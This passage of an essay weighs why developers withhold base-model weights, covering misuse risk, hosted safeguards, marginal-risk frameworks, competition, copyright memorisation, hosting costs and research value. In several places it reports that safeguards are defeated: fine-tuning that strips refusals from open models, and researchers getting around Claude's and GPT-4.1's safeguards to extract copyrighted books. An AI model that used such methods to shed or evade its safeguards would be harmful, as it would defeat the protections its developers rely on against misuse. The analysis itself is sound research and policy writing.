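A more important obstacle to misuse is that base models are harder to direct. Ouyang and colleagues warned in 2022 that making a model better at following instructions also makes it easier to misuse. A base model may respond to a harmful request by producing more requests, as GPT-3 did with the question about the moon landing. However, *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that this difficulty is not a dependable safeguard, and that base models'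 output can be as harmful as that of models fine-tuned for malicious purposes. The difficulty probably deters casual users more than determined ones.

The best-known examples of GPT-4 giving dangerous answers come from "GPT-4-early", a version with minimal safety measures, rather than from the base model. Before the launch in March 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts look for harmful behaviour in early versions of GPT-4. It then published answers from GPT-4-early beside those from "GPT-4-launch", which had gone through safety training. GPT-4-early often complied with dangerous requests, for example by helping to plan attacks or find illegal goods, while GPT-4-launch usually refused.

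GPT-4-early lacked most of the safety training, but OpenAI had already fine-tuned it to follow instructions, so it was much closer to a helpful-only model than to the base model. OpenAI left the base model out of the comparison because the experts had found it hard to use for bringing out the behaviour they were looking for.

The results for GPT-4-early therefore show what the model could do once it followed instructions but rarely refused, not how much a malicious user would have got from the base model. The experts' difficulties suggest that such a user would have got less, at least if they were new to base models. OpenAI had chosen the experts mainly for their knowledge of fields such as chemistry and cybersecurity, and a user with as much practice with base models as janus might have done better.

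### Protecting a hosted base model

A developer that hosts a base model can guard against misuse without relying on refusals. It can monitor use, set usage limits and ban users, as any hosted service can. It can also permit only certain applications, as Ouyang and colleagues suggest.

OpenAI used measures of this kind for GPT-3. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021, which Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) took as a sign that the company thought it could monitor the model well enough. OpenAI gave developers a free content filter and banned some material outright, including adult content, because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. After its first two years of hosting, OpenAI reported that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most," and a developer that hosts its model can respond to such unexpected misuse.

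Monitoring has limits, though. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are automatically safer, since their safeguards can fail. They also point out that some harmful uses look just like legitimate ones. Someone who asks a model to find flaws in software, for example, may want to fix them or exploit them.

A developer that hosts a base model also gives up the protection of trained refusals. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 report that people could still get around the model's refusals and that the company also needed to monitor use. Filters presumably also work better alongside refusals. If a model could give serious help with a biological attack, a single missed request might matter, and the measures OpenAI used for GPT-3 would not be enough.

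Vetting can partly make up for this loss. A few dozen researchers with known employers and stated projects are much easier to monitor than the general public, and they have more to lose by breaking the rules. OpenAI chose this approach for the GPT-4 base model. The risk of misuse is therefore a better reason for keeping a frontier base model off general sale than for denying it to every outside researcher.

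### Published weights

Refusals guard against misuse much less when a model's weights are published than when the model is hosted, because users who have the weights can train the refusals away. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this harder. OpenAI removed nearly all of gpt-oss-120b's refusals in its own worst-case tests.

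| How people get access | Protection for a post-trained model | Protection for a base model |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | Refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans | Filters, monitoring and account bans |
| Downloadable weights | Refusals that users can remove | Few refusals, but more work to make the model useful |

A developer gives up far more protection by publishing an assistant's weights than by hosting a base model. The risk of misuse can explain why a company would keep all its weights private, but it doesn't explain well why a company would publish an assistant's weights and withhold only the base model's, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Alibaba did with its largest Qwen3 models. A base model might, however, be a better starting point for harmful training.

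Removing dangerous material from the pretraining data is a safeguard that does work on base weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers filtered out text on biological hazards. The resulting model was over ten times more resistant to learning that material through later fine-tuning than models with safeguards added in post-training.

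Where filtering works, a developer can publish a base model that lacks some of the knowledge a harmful user might want. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but less well for narrow topics, and OpenAI's version had little apparent effect on gpt-oss. Filtering may also be unsuitable for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

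### How to judge marginal risk

Even a dangerous ability adds little risk if people can already get it elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues developed a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open weights, one threat at a time:

1. Identify the threat, including who might misuse the model, how they would do it, and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a government agency pose different problems.
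2. Work out how much risk already exists without open models.
3. Identify existing defences, such as spam filters or laws against distributing abusive images.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds little, while a flood of AI-generated abuse images could overwhelm the police.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, including by using AI themselves.
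6. State the assumptions and uncertainties behind the assessment.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open models increased the risk, though this did not make the studies wrong.

The researchers also assessed two examples themselves. They judged the marginal risk of using open models to find software flaws to be low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. They considered sexual images of real people made without their consent a substantial risk. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and many of these models could run on a phone.

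They made this judgement about software flaws in February 2024, assuming that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. The judgement may therefore not apply to the far more capable models of 2026.

### An old base model and a new one

The same steps can help with base models. Suppose the threat is that someone uses a model for help with a biological weapon, and a developer is considering whether to publish base weights. The answer depends heavily on whether the model is an old one, such as code-davinci-002, or an unreleased frontier model with no public equal:

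| Step | Old base model of the GPT-3.5 class | Unreleased frontier base model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A novice looking for help | The same novice, or a skilled group that can post-train the model |
| Existing risk | Anyone can download stronger base models | Anyone can download weaker models or use a hosted assistant |
| Existing defences | Controls on dangerous materials and checks on orders for synthetic DNA | The same controls, but no monitoring by the developer once the weights are public |
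| Marginal risk | Close to zero | Possibly large, depending on the model's lead |
| Ease of defence | Little new to defend against | Defences may take years, and the developer cannot recall the weights |
| Main uncertainty | Whether the model has memorised private text that newer models have not | How much a base model helps, and how soon public models will catch up |

code-davinci-002 is much weaker than base models that are now public. In OpenAI's GPT-4 report, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% on MMLU. DeepSeek's V4-Pro-Base, which anyone can download, scored slightly higher on the harder MMLU-Pro. Someone looking for a base model to misuse would have no reason to choose code-davinci-002. The risk was harder to judge in March 2023, when far fewer strong base models were public, but the risk of misuse cannot explain why OpenAI would keep the model unavailable today.

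The misuse argument for withholding a frontier model depends on how long the model would stay ahead of open-weight ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts leading closed models less than a year ahead of leading open-weight models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate of six months to a year. Axios reports that in July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the US frontier. If open developers would match a model in eight months anyway, publishing it brings the danger forward by eight months.

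The risk of misuse could still be serious. Amodei worries that future models could help attackers quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Publishing the base weights of a model with a clear lead in biology could therefore be much more dangerous than publishing those of a model that leads only in, say, mathematics.

Hosting the same frontier model for vetted researchers would add less risk. The developer could still monitor them and cut off access, so the added risk would come only from requests that refusals would have stopped but the other safeguards missed.

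Mowshowitz's worry that small steps add up applies here too, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives the same warning. If each release added 5% to the existing risk, 15 releases would more than double it. Competition can make this worse because some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken safeguards when a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones, as GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains.

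The risk of misuse is a good reason to be careful with models that are even slightly more capable than those already public, but it does not justify withholding a GPT-3.5-class model, because keeping it private would not reduce the total amount of misuse.

Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework cannot determine whether a model should be released. It does not include a comparison of benefits and risks, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

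### Evidence of actual harm

The clearest evidence of harm from open weights concerns images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Researchers have also found open models that people fine-tuned for malicious tasks. These cases show that some people will alter published weights to cause harm, but they don't show that publishing the base version of a language model increases that harm.

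In biology, a large laboratory trial found that AI helped novices less than many experts had expected. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the automated safety filters switched off.

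Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks.

The trial does not rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People in the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

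The trial is only indirect evidence about base models, because the participants used assistants. Novices would probably find a base model harder to work with, so it might help them even less. But a skilled group could post-train a base model for its own purposes, and a trial of novices doesn't measure how much that group would gain. The models were also from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. At most, the trial is evidence that access to a model's knowledge was not enough to make novices dangerous in 2025.

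### Precaution and irreversibility

The lack of strong evidence of misuse risk is central to the case against withholding models. The August 2025 AI Frontiers commentary argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It also argues that governments should consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how certain those estimates are.

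The commentary also argues that others besides developers can guard against misuse. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can fix software flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. A drawback of keeping the best models closed is that researchers and businesses come to depend on a few companies whose models they cannot inspect or change. The commentary suggests that, rather than impose restrictions, governments could if necessary require developers to have outsiders test frontier models before release and to document why they decided to publish them.

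But the commentary concedes that open models are easier to misuse than equivalent closed ones, and that a developer that discovers a danger after release may be unable to withdraw the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) raises the same problem. This makes wrongly withholding weights easier to correct than wrongly releasing them, because a developer can publish safe weights after a delay but cannot take back dangerous ones. A developer that waits for clear evidence of harm may therefore get it too late to act on it.

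This reply is strong for a model well ahead of its public rivals, particularly if further tests could soon show how dangerous the model is. It weakens as other developers catch up, because waiting then prevents less harm. Taken alone, it would also justify withholding every model forever, since some uncertainty always remains. Developers therefore need a standard for deciding when the evidence is good enough, such as the fixed limit OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

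Irreversibility also gives no reason to refuse hosted access, which a developer can end within days, as OpenAI first planned to do with code-davinci-002.

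## How far do commercial reasons explain withholding?

The risk of misuse leaves some decisions largely unexplained, such as publishing an assistant without its base model, or keeping a model as old as code-davinci-002 private. Commercial motives may explain more. A developer may fear that rivals will build on its base model, that the model will give away training secrets, or that it will attract lawsuits. The model may also cost more to offer than it earns. Each motive predicts something different:

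| Possible reason | What it predicts | What developers have said |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals could build on the model | Leading companies keep their weights, and companies that publish an assistant hold back its base version | No known statement about base models in particular |
| The model could reveal training secrets | Companies that hide their methods also keep their base models private | OpenAI cited competition and safety for hiding how it made GPT-4 |
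| Copyright and privacy | Companies facing lawsuits avoid releasing models that reproduce their training text | No known statement |
| Low demand, running costs and reputation | Companies stop hosting base models that few people use, but have less reason to keep the files private | OpenAI cited low usage, computing capacity and reliability |

### Could rivals build on a base model?

Pretraining is usually the most expensive part of making a model, and a rival that obtains a base model can skip it. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a base model can improve with comparatively little further training. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on example answers. The researchers suspected that human-written solutions, which often leave out checking and second thoughts, would limit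 the strategies the model could discover.

The training repeated a simple cycle:

1. The model attempted 32 problems, 16 times each. The problems came from fields such as mathematics, programming and logic, where software can check the answer.
2. The software scored each attempt for a correct answer and for following a required layout, with equal weight on the two.
3. The training method compared each attempt's score with the scores of the other attempts at the same problem.
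4. It then adjusted the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, with limits on how much the model could change at once.

The comparison in the third step uses this formula:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here r is an attempt's score and A, its "advantage", determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, then, ignoring the score for layout, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Rare successes therefore get the strongest encouragement. But if the model never solves a problem, all the scores are the same and it learns nothing from that problem, so the method depends on a base model that sometimes succeeds.

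DeepSeek-V3-Base solved problems often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours, which would have cost $202,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. This figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the pretraining of V3-Base, but a rival that downloaded V3-Base wouldn't have had to pay for the pretraining.

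A rival might not get the same result from another base model. Guo and colleagues note that V3-Base was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, which helped it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to build on. R1-Zero was also not ready to sell. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and it scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well a model answers people's requests, compared with 87.6 for the finished DeepSeek-R1. To close that gap, DeepSeek needed example conversations and more reinforcement learning, which cost an estimated further $92,000 and added only two points to the AIME score.

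DeepSeek published V3-Base before showing what reinforcement learning could do with it, and kept publishing base models afterwards. If DeepSeek worried that rivals would apply reinforcement learning to them too, other considerations mattered more.

Other companies have since built models on published weights. According to its *INTELLECT-3* page, the US company Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-3, a reasoning model with 106 billion parameters, by applying supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a base model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Prime Intellect reports that INTELLECT-3 outperformed other models of its size, and it published the model's weights along with its training software and data.

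Composer 2 is a more commercially important case, but it probably did not start from a base version. The US software company Cursor launched this coding model in March 2026 and built it on Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's Rush calls Kimi K2.5 an "open base model". However, the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) found no published base weights, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* collection listed only the post-trained model. Cursor seems to use "base model" for whatever model it starts from, as OpenAI does in its fine-tuning service.

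Moonshot could have given Cursor an unpublished base version privately. Moonshot said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks as part of an authorised commercial partnership. But *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2's successor, Composer 2.5, started from Kimi K2.5's open weights and followed the same recipe. This makes it less likely that Composer 2 used a private base version.

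Cursor did extensive training of its own. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued pretraining on a large amount of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The finished model scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing in several programming languages. The previous Composer scored 47.9 and 65.9, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. Cursor did not mention Kimi in its launch post.

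Cursor's choice of starting model suggests what a rival wants from another developer's weights. Cursor compared Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on knowledge of programming libraries, tracking a long series of edits, and predicting Cursor's private code. Kimi K2.5 scored highest on knowledge, at 83.2%, and DeepSeek V3.2 did best on the other two tests. Cursor chose Kimi because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on the company's systems. It deliberately ignored tests of coding agents, because reinforcement learning can drastically change how well a model does on them. Cursor was therefore mainly looking for knowledge and basic skills, which come largely from pretraining.

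But Cursor could get these from a model that had already been through post-training. This weakens the idea that withholding only the base version protects a developer from competitors. OpenAI published gpt-oss without base versions, which might have made some kinds of post-training harder, since Guo and colleagues found that early fine-tuning on human answers can hinder a model's exploration. Withholding the base versions would not have stopped a company like Cursor from turning the published model into a competing product.

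Competition explains much better why a developer would keep all of a leading model's weights private. If a company that sells access to its best model released the weights, rivals would get the result of its pretraining, and some could sell an improved version for less. The effect on the original developer can still be mixed. Composer 2 competes with Moonshot's own coding models, but Moonshot publicly welcomed it and had a commercial arrangement covering it.

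Fear of helping rivals is a poor reason to refuse hosted access to a base model, because customers who can only send it text cannot continue its training. They could train their own models on its output, but they can also do that with an assistant's output, which is usually closer to what a rival wants to sell. And rivals have no reason to build on OpenAI's code-davinci-002 now that they can download much stronger models.

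### What would a base model give away?

OpenAI has said more about why it keeps technical details secret than about why it withholds base models. In the GPT-4 report, it cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as reasons for leaving out the model's size and design, hardware, amount of computing, training data and training method. It did not say which mattered more, though it planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh both against the scientific value of openness.

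Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, ranked competition above safety as a reason for withholding. In an interview published the day after GPT-4's launch, he told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He said GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a long time to develop, and many companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to become more important as models became capable of greater harm. He gave Kahn (2023) the same ranking in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, which adds that OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to copy its achievement quickly.

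In the Verge interview, Sutskever also said OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its work openly in its early years. He predicted that within a few years everyone would see that publishing powerful AI was unwise. Meta and DeepSeek have since published far stronger models than those of early 2023, so the prediction has not come true for the industry as a whole.

Sutskever was discussing training details and open publication, not hosted access to a base model. In the same interview, he agreed that outside study of models was useful, and Vincent notes that OpenAI gave some academic and research institutions access for this reason. OpenAI's offer of the GPT-4 base model to researchers that month was consistent with his position, because a company can let people use a base model on its servers without telling them how the model was made.

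Early efforts to imitate GPT-3 show what rivals gain from different kinds of openness. OpenAI described GPT-3's design and many of its training settings in 2020 but did not release the weights. EleutherAI, a research group of mostly part-time contributors, based the settings for GPT-NeoX-20B on GPT-3's because it could not afford to search for better ones. By a rough estimate, knowing all of these settings would save 1% to 20% of the computing cost of reproducing a model like GPT-3. EleutherAI still had to write its own training software and collect its own data, which probably delayed it more.

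Outsiders first got the weights of a model as large as GPT-3 in 2022, when Meta shared OPT-175B. By then, Google and DeepMind had trained better models than GPT-3 without its weights, so they had little to learn from a comparable model about building the next one. Smaller groups had more to gain, since they could study and fine-tune a model they could not have afforded to pretrain. If OpenAI's main concern was its strongest competitors, it had more reason to hide how it trained a new model than the weights of an old one.

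Weights do reveal some of that recipe. Anyone who has them can see how large the model is and how its parts fit together, but an assistant's weights show this just as well as its base model's do. The base model could provide more evidence about the training data, because its probabilities should follow the pretraining text more closely than the assistant's do. This may make it easier to tell what kinds of text the model was trained on, how recent that text was, and whether it included other chatbots' output.

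Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek report that the web pages used to train V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. They say DeepSeek did not deliberately include such text in the last stage of pretraining. A company that did train on a rival's output might not want outsiders to search its base model for traces of that output.

Even so, having a model's weights seems to matter more than whether the model is a base model or an assistant. Cursor chose its starting model partly by measuring how well each candidate predicted every token of Cursor's private code. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives this result for Kimi K2.5, which was already post-trained, but not for GPT-5.4 or Claude, probably because their hosted services do not return the necessary probabilities. Someone with an assistant's weights can therefore run many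 of the same tests as someone with a base model's.

Rivals also can't learn much from either base or assistant weights about the make-up of the training data, one of the details OpenAI wanted to protect. But publishing a base model alongside its assistant lets them see what post-training changed, as some observers suggested about gpt-oss. This is probably the best secrecy argument for withholding only the base model, though no developer appears to have made it.

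Secrets also lose value with age. In 2026, competitors would probably learn little from OpenAI's 2022 training methods, unless OpenAI still uses some of the same data.

### Copyright and private data

Base models pose a legal risk because they can memorise passages of their training text and reproduce them word for word. A model can learn a passage's exact wording if it appears many times in the pretraining data. Popular books are especially likely to be memorised because people copy and quote them all over the web.

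Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that how much of a book a model memorises varies widely. Most of the models they tested had memorised little of most books. But the 50-token passages that Llama 3.1 70B was more likely than not to reproduce covered 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with about 4% for the largest of Meta's original LLaMA models.

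This is a demanding measure. For a model to have a 50% chance of producing exactly the right 50 tokens, its average probability for each one has to be about 98.6%:

$$0.986^{50} \approx 0.5$$

A model that has learned only the story would almost never reach this level over a long passage, because there are many ways to word the same events.

Closed assistants can memorise books too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four hosted models and measured how much of the same Harry Potter book each one reproduced almost word for word:

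| Hosted model | Share of the book reproduced |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 42% for Llama, because the researchers used a different measure. They are also a poor basis for ranking the four companies, because the researchers adapted their approach to each model and had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so its low score may reflect better safeguards rather than less memorisation.

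The results suggest that post-training can make a model less likely to recite a book without removing the book from its weights. A developer therefore cannot avoid the legal problem by releasing only the assistant's weights, because users can train away its refusals. On a hosted service, however, the developer can also block long quotations as the model produces them, whether it is an assistant or a base model.

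Several lawsuits have made memorisation a practical concern. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, its complaint included long passages from its articles that GPT-4 had reproduced. In November 2022, programmers had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a programming assistant built on Codex, partly because it could reproduce their code without the credit their licences required. OpenAI announced the end of Codex four months after the programmers sued. Nothing in its notices connects the two events, and it continued to host code-davinci-002 for researchers, but the case would have given it a reason not to publish the model's weights.

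If the law treats a model's weights as a copy of the material the model has memorised, a company that publishes them may be distributing that copy to everyone who downloads the model, even if nobody ever asks for the text. Two European courts reached different results on this question in November 2025. In a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights organisation, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that the weights of an image model were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the pictures. Both were first-instance rulings, made under different laws and about different kinds of model, so developers could not be sure how other courts would treat a published base model.

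Meta's record suggests that legal exposure does not decide whether companies release base models. A group of authors sued Meta in July 2023 over the books it had used to train LLaMA. While the case was under way, Meta released base versions of Llama 3.1, including the 70-billion-parameter model that had memorised much of Harry Potter, and of Llama 4. In June 2025, the judge ruled for Meta on the main copyright claim, largely because the authors offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books.

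The lawsuit may have affected what Meta said about its data more than what it released. The authors who sued relied on Meta's own description of LLaMA's training data, which named a collection that included pirated books. Meta released Llama 2 later that month without describing its training data in comparable detail. It has not said that the lawsuit was the reason, and it may have become more secretive because the models had become more valuable.

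Vincent asked OpenAI's Sutskever in March 2023 whether legal liability was one reason for not disclosing GPT-4's training data. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology", and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as it withheld the number of parameters. He did not answer when asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data included no pirated material. His reply supports the competitive explanation, but a company facing possible lawsuits had little reason to give a legal one.

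Privacy raises a similar problem. A model may memorise some of the names, addresses and other personal details on web pages. If a person objects, a developer can block the information from appearing in a hosted model's output, but cannot remove it from weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a reason to be careful about publishing any weights, and perhaps more so for a base model, which has not been trained to refuse requests for private information.

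No developer appears to have publicly given copyright or privacy as its reason for withholding a base model, so their influence is an inference. But these risks, unlike the fear of rivals, persist after a model becomes outdated. A model from 2022 may still contain a book, a programmer's code or somebody's address, and publishing the model could create new legal trouble for a company that no longer earns anything from it.

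### What does a rarely used model cost?

Low demand is the first economic reason not to host a base model. In July 2023, OpenAI reported that its chat service accounted for 97% of GPT usage on its API, leaving at most 3% for completions. Base models are also downloaded less when their weights are open. In a 2026 listing of Moonshot AI's models on Hugging Face, Kimi-K2-Base had about 9,900 recent downloads, compared with 823,000 and 1.38 million for two versions trained to follow instructions. Moonshot released no base version of Kimi K2.5, perhaps because few people had used the earlier one, although it has not said so.

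Low demand is expensive for a host because a large model has to occupy chips even when nobody is using it. Suppose a base model needs eight high-end chips, as a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B does, and each chip costs $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed. The cost of keeping the model available is:

$$8 \times \$2 \times 24 = \$384 \text{ a day}$$

The chips needed to serve a base model cost about $140,000 a year. At $2 per million tokens, the price OpenAI charged for davinci-002, customers would have to use 192 million tokens a day to cover that cost. The developer also can't simply run the base model on the chips that serve its assistant, because the two models have different weights and each set takes up memory.

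These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI has not published davinci-002's size, and a smaller model would need fewer chips. A developer could also load a base model only when someone requests it, or open it to researchers for a few days each month. Users would have to wait, but that would be acceptable for many research projects. Even $140,000 a year is a small sum for a company with many billions of dollars in revenue. The other possible uses of the chips probably matter more than the money when computing capacity is short, as OpenAI said it was in 2023.

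Support adds to the expense. Engineers have to keep an old model working as the company changes its hardware and software, and someone has to maintain its documentation, monitor its use and answer customers' questions. Base models may need more support than their small number of users would suggest, because a customer who expects an assistant may think the model is faulty when it responds to a question with more questions. The reasons OpenAI gave for its later retirements, reliability and an easier choice of models, fit this explanation.

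A company may also worry that a base model's output will damage its reputation. The model continues whatever text a user supplies, including racist jokes and conspiracy theories, and people who share screenshots of the output rarely explain what a base model is. Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, said in 2022 that ethical concerns were the most important reason Google had not released its language models. She acknowledged that this could sound like public relations, but said her managers were genuinely worried about the technology falling into the wrong hands. Her account mixes concerns about reputation and misuse, which are hard for outsiders to tell apart.

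Meta was embarrassed in this way in November 2022 by Galactica, a language model for scientific text. It took the public demonstration off its website after about three days, when users showed that the model would produce convincing but false scientific writing, but it left the model itself available to researchers. Evidently Meta did not see the embarrassment as a reason to withdraw the weights.

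Hosting costs can explain why OpenAI stopped serving code-davinci-002 and davinci-002, and perhaps why it never put the GPT-4 base model on general sale, but they cannot explain why it keeps the old weights private. If OpenAI published the weights, other people would pay for the chips to run them, and OpenAI would not have to promise any support. It already distributes GPT-2 and gpt-oss this way.

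To publish an old model, a company would have to prepare the files, review the licence and check for legal problems. Journalists might still report whatever the model wrote as the company's work. This effort and risk are small compared with the cost of developing a model, but the company may expect even less in return. An outdated base model would win it few customers, and most of the benefit would go to researchers. A company could therefore keep such a model private without a strong reason, because nobody inside has enough to gain from releasing it. This is an inference from the incentives. OpenAI has explained why it stopped hosting its old base models, but it does not appear to have explained why it has not published their weights.

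## What does research lose, and which forms of access are proposed?

Researchers would probably gain the most from wider access to base models. They cannot tell from an assistant alone which of its behaviours come from pretraining and which from post-training, so to study that question they need the base model as well. Some studies need only the base model's text output, while others need its probabilities, its internal activity, or a copy that researchers can train further.

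### Which stage of training causes a behaviour?

Researchers who don't know how a company trained a model may attribute its behaviour to training that never took place. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of janus, who later tested the GPT-4 base model. In 2022, janus tried to explain an OpenAI model's behaviour by assuming the company had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, then heard from several sources that it had not. Another team left out a comparison of GPT-3 and InstructGPT because it could not tell whether the two shared a base model.

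Researchers can make such comparisons themselves when the weights are published. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base and tested both versions on 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each. The base model got 10.0% of its attempts right, and the trained model got 19.3%.

The researchers then ran the two models side by side. Where both gave the same token the highest probability, the base model wrote the next token. Where they differed, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice. This happened at only about 4% of tokens, but it raised accuracy to 18.4%, which is most of the gain from reinforcement learning:

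$$\frac{18.44-10.00}{19.32-10.00}\approx 0.91$$

Making the base model start with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain, much as "Okay" had helped Olmo. Most of the rest came from later choices. When the researchers used the base model's own top choice at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Each inserted token also changes what the base model writes next, so the 4% figure does not mean that reinforcement learning had little effect. Responses with the insertions were almost twice as long as the base model's own.

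*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on what the base model can already do. In the paper's synthetic experiments, rewarding correct answers helped only models that already reached some complete solutions, and being able to do the individual steps was not enough. Without the base version of a closed developer's model, outsiders cannot check what the model could do before reinforcement learning.

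The lack of large new base models also clearly limited one study. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models' predictions matched human behaviour more closely than those of their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, although the average differences were small. The best match was Qwen2.5-72B, and the paper notes that Alibaba offers no larger base models in its latest generations. Base models had improved from one Qwen generation to the next, so a large new one might match people better still, but outsiders can't check.

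### Calibration and forecasting

OpenAI's finding that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated concerned multiple-choice questions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether the same holds when models answer in their own words:

1. They gave a model five worked examples and a question, and collected 50 responses.
2. They grouped responses with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".
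3. They treated the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses said Paris, the model was 70% confident.
4. They checked whether answers with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time.

Across more than 650 evaluations, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the model stayed fairly well calibrated after fine-tuning on example answers, but not after it was also trained on preferences.

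Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the pretraining loss. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by giving its most likely answers less probability. Pretraining should remove errors that are this easy to correct, provided the model can predict early in its response how likely it is to give each answer. That condition often fails when a model has to reason its way to an answer. Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were underconfident, meaning that their most common answer was right more often than its share of the responses implied.

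This experiment needs only text from the model, so researchers could run it on a hosted base model without seeing the weights.

A base model can also help reduce overconfidence in the assistant trained from it. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model as a reference when no answer key is available. An earlier method used only questions on which the base model and assistant agreed. SupportCal also uses questions on which they disagree, giving each a weight that depends on how far the base model and other pretrained models support the answer.

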